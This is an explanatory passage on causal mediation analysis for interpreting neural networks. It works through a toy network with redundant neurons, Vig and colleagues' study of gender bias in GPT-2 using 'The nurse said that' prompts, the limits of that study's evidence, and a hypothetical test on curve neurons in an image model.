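total effect = Y(X ← s) − Y(X ← s′)

direct effect = Y(X ← s, A ← A(s′)) − Y(X ← s′)

indirect effect = Y(X ← s′, A ← A(s)) − Y(X ← s′)

To measure the direct effect, the researcher adds the feature but holds the neuron at the activation it has without the feature. To measure the indirect effect, she leaves the feature out but sets the neuron to the activation it would have with the feature present. She then averages each effect over many pairs of inputs. If c is A(s′), the shrinkage is the total effect minus the direct effect.

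Changing x from 0 to 1 in the four-neuron network has a total effect of 1, which divides as follows:

| Mediator | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b alone or c alone | 1 | 1 |
| b and c together | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 |

Measuring the indirect effect identifies b and c individually, which neither stimuli nor zero ablation could do. The indirect effect is 0 for a, which the network doesn't use, and for d, which doesn't respond to x. Together, b and c carry the entire total effect.

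For b alone, the direct and indirect effects add up to 2, twice the total, because b and c duplicate each other and either can pass on the signal by itself. The shrinkage for b is 0, because c passes on the signal when b can't. The researcher therefore needs to look at both effects. A neuron with a large indirect effect and no shrinkage probably has a backup.

The direction of the change also matters. If x goes from 1 to 0, the total effect is −1, but the direct and indirect effects for b are both 0. The indirect effect is 0 because lowering b alone doesn't change the output while c is still 1, and the direct effect is 0 because keeping b at 1 is enough to keep the output at 1. Someone who tested only this direction would miss b's role in producing the output.

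### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They divided the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun, here "he", by that of the more stereotypical one, which gives 3.1/22.4, or 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" rose to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1.

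They reported effects as proportional changes, so the total effect in this example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron at that word the activation it has for "man":

indirect effect = (ratio with the neuron's value from "man") / (ratio for "nurse") − 1

For example, if changing one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5. The reported effects are averages over 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions.

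The average total effect was about 112 in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model learned the bias in training. The indirect effects were concentrated in relatively few neurons. When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons with the largest individual effects together, a tiny fraction of the neurons had as much effect as all of them. Most of these were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer, with another small increase in the middle layers.

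This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can carry most of the difference between "nurse" and "man". It is weaker evidence about where the model works out gender. The embedding is the model's first representation of the word, so changing all its neurons at "nurse" is almost the same as typing "man", and we should expect a strong effect there. The smaller effects in the middle layers are more informative about what the model does with the word afterwards.

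The study also provides little evidence about individual neurons, because Vig and colleagues report results for the top 5% of neurons in each layer and add neurons in sets of 96. Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's representation, not MLP neurons.

A more basic difficulty is that "nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender. Only "nurse" is a profession, and a neuron's activation for "man" may reflect that difference too. A pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" would isolate gender better. Mediation therefore depends on careful stimuli as much as a tuning curve does, because the indirect effect includes every difference between the two inputs that passes through the neuron.

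The same design would suit the curve neurons. A researcher could take a photograph of a clock and redraw its round rim as a polygon, leaving the hands and numerals unchanged. If the network's score for "clock" fell by 4, she could run the polygon version again with the curve neurons set to their activations on the original photograph. If the score then rose by 3, those neurons can restore three-quarters of what the round rim contributed. If it didn't rise at all, the curve neurons may still detect the rim, but restoring their activations alone doesn't help the network recognise the clock.
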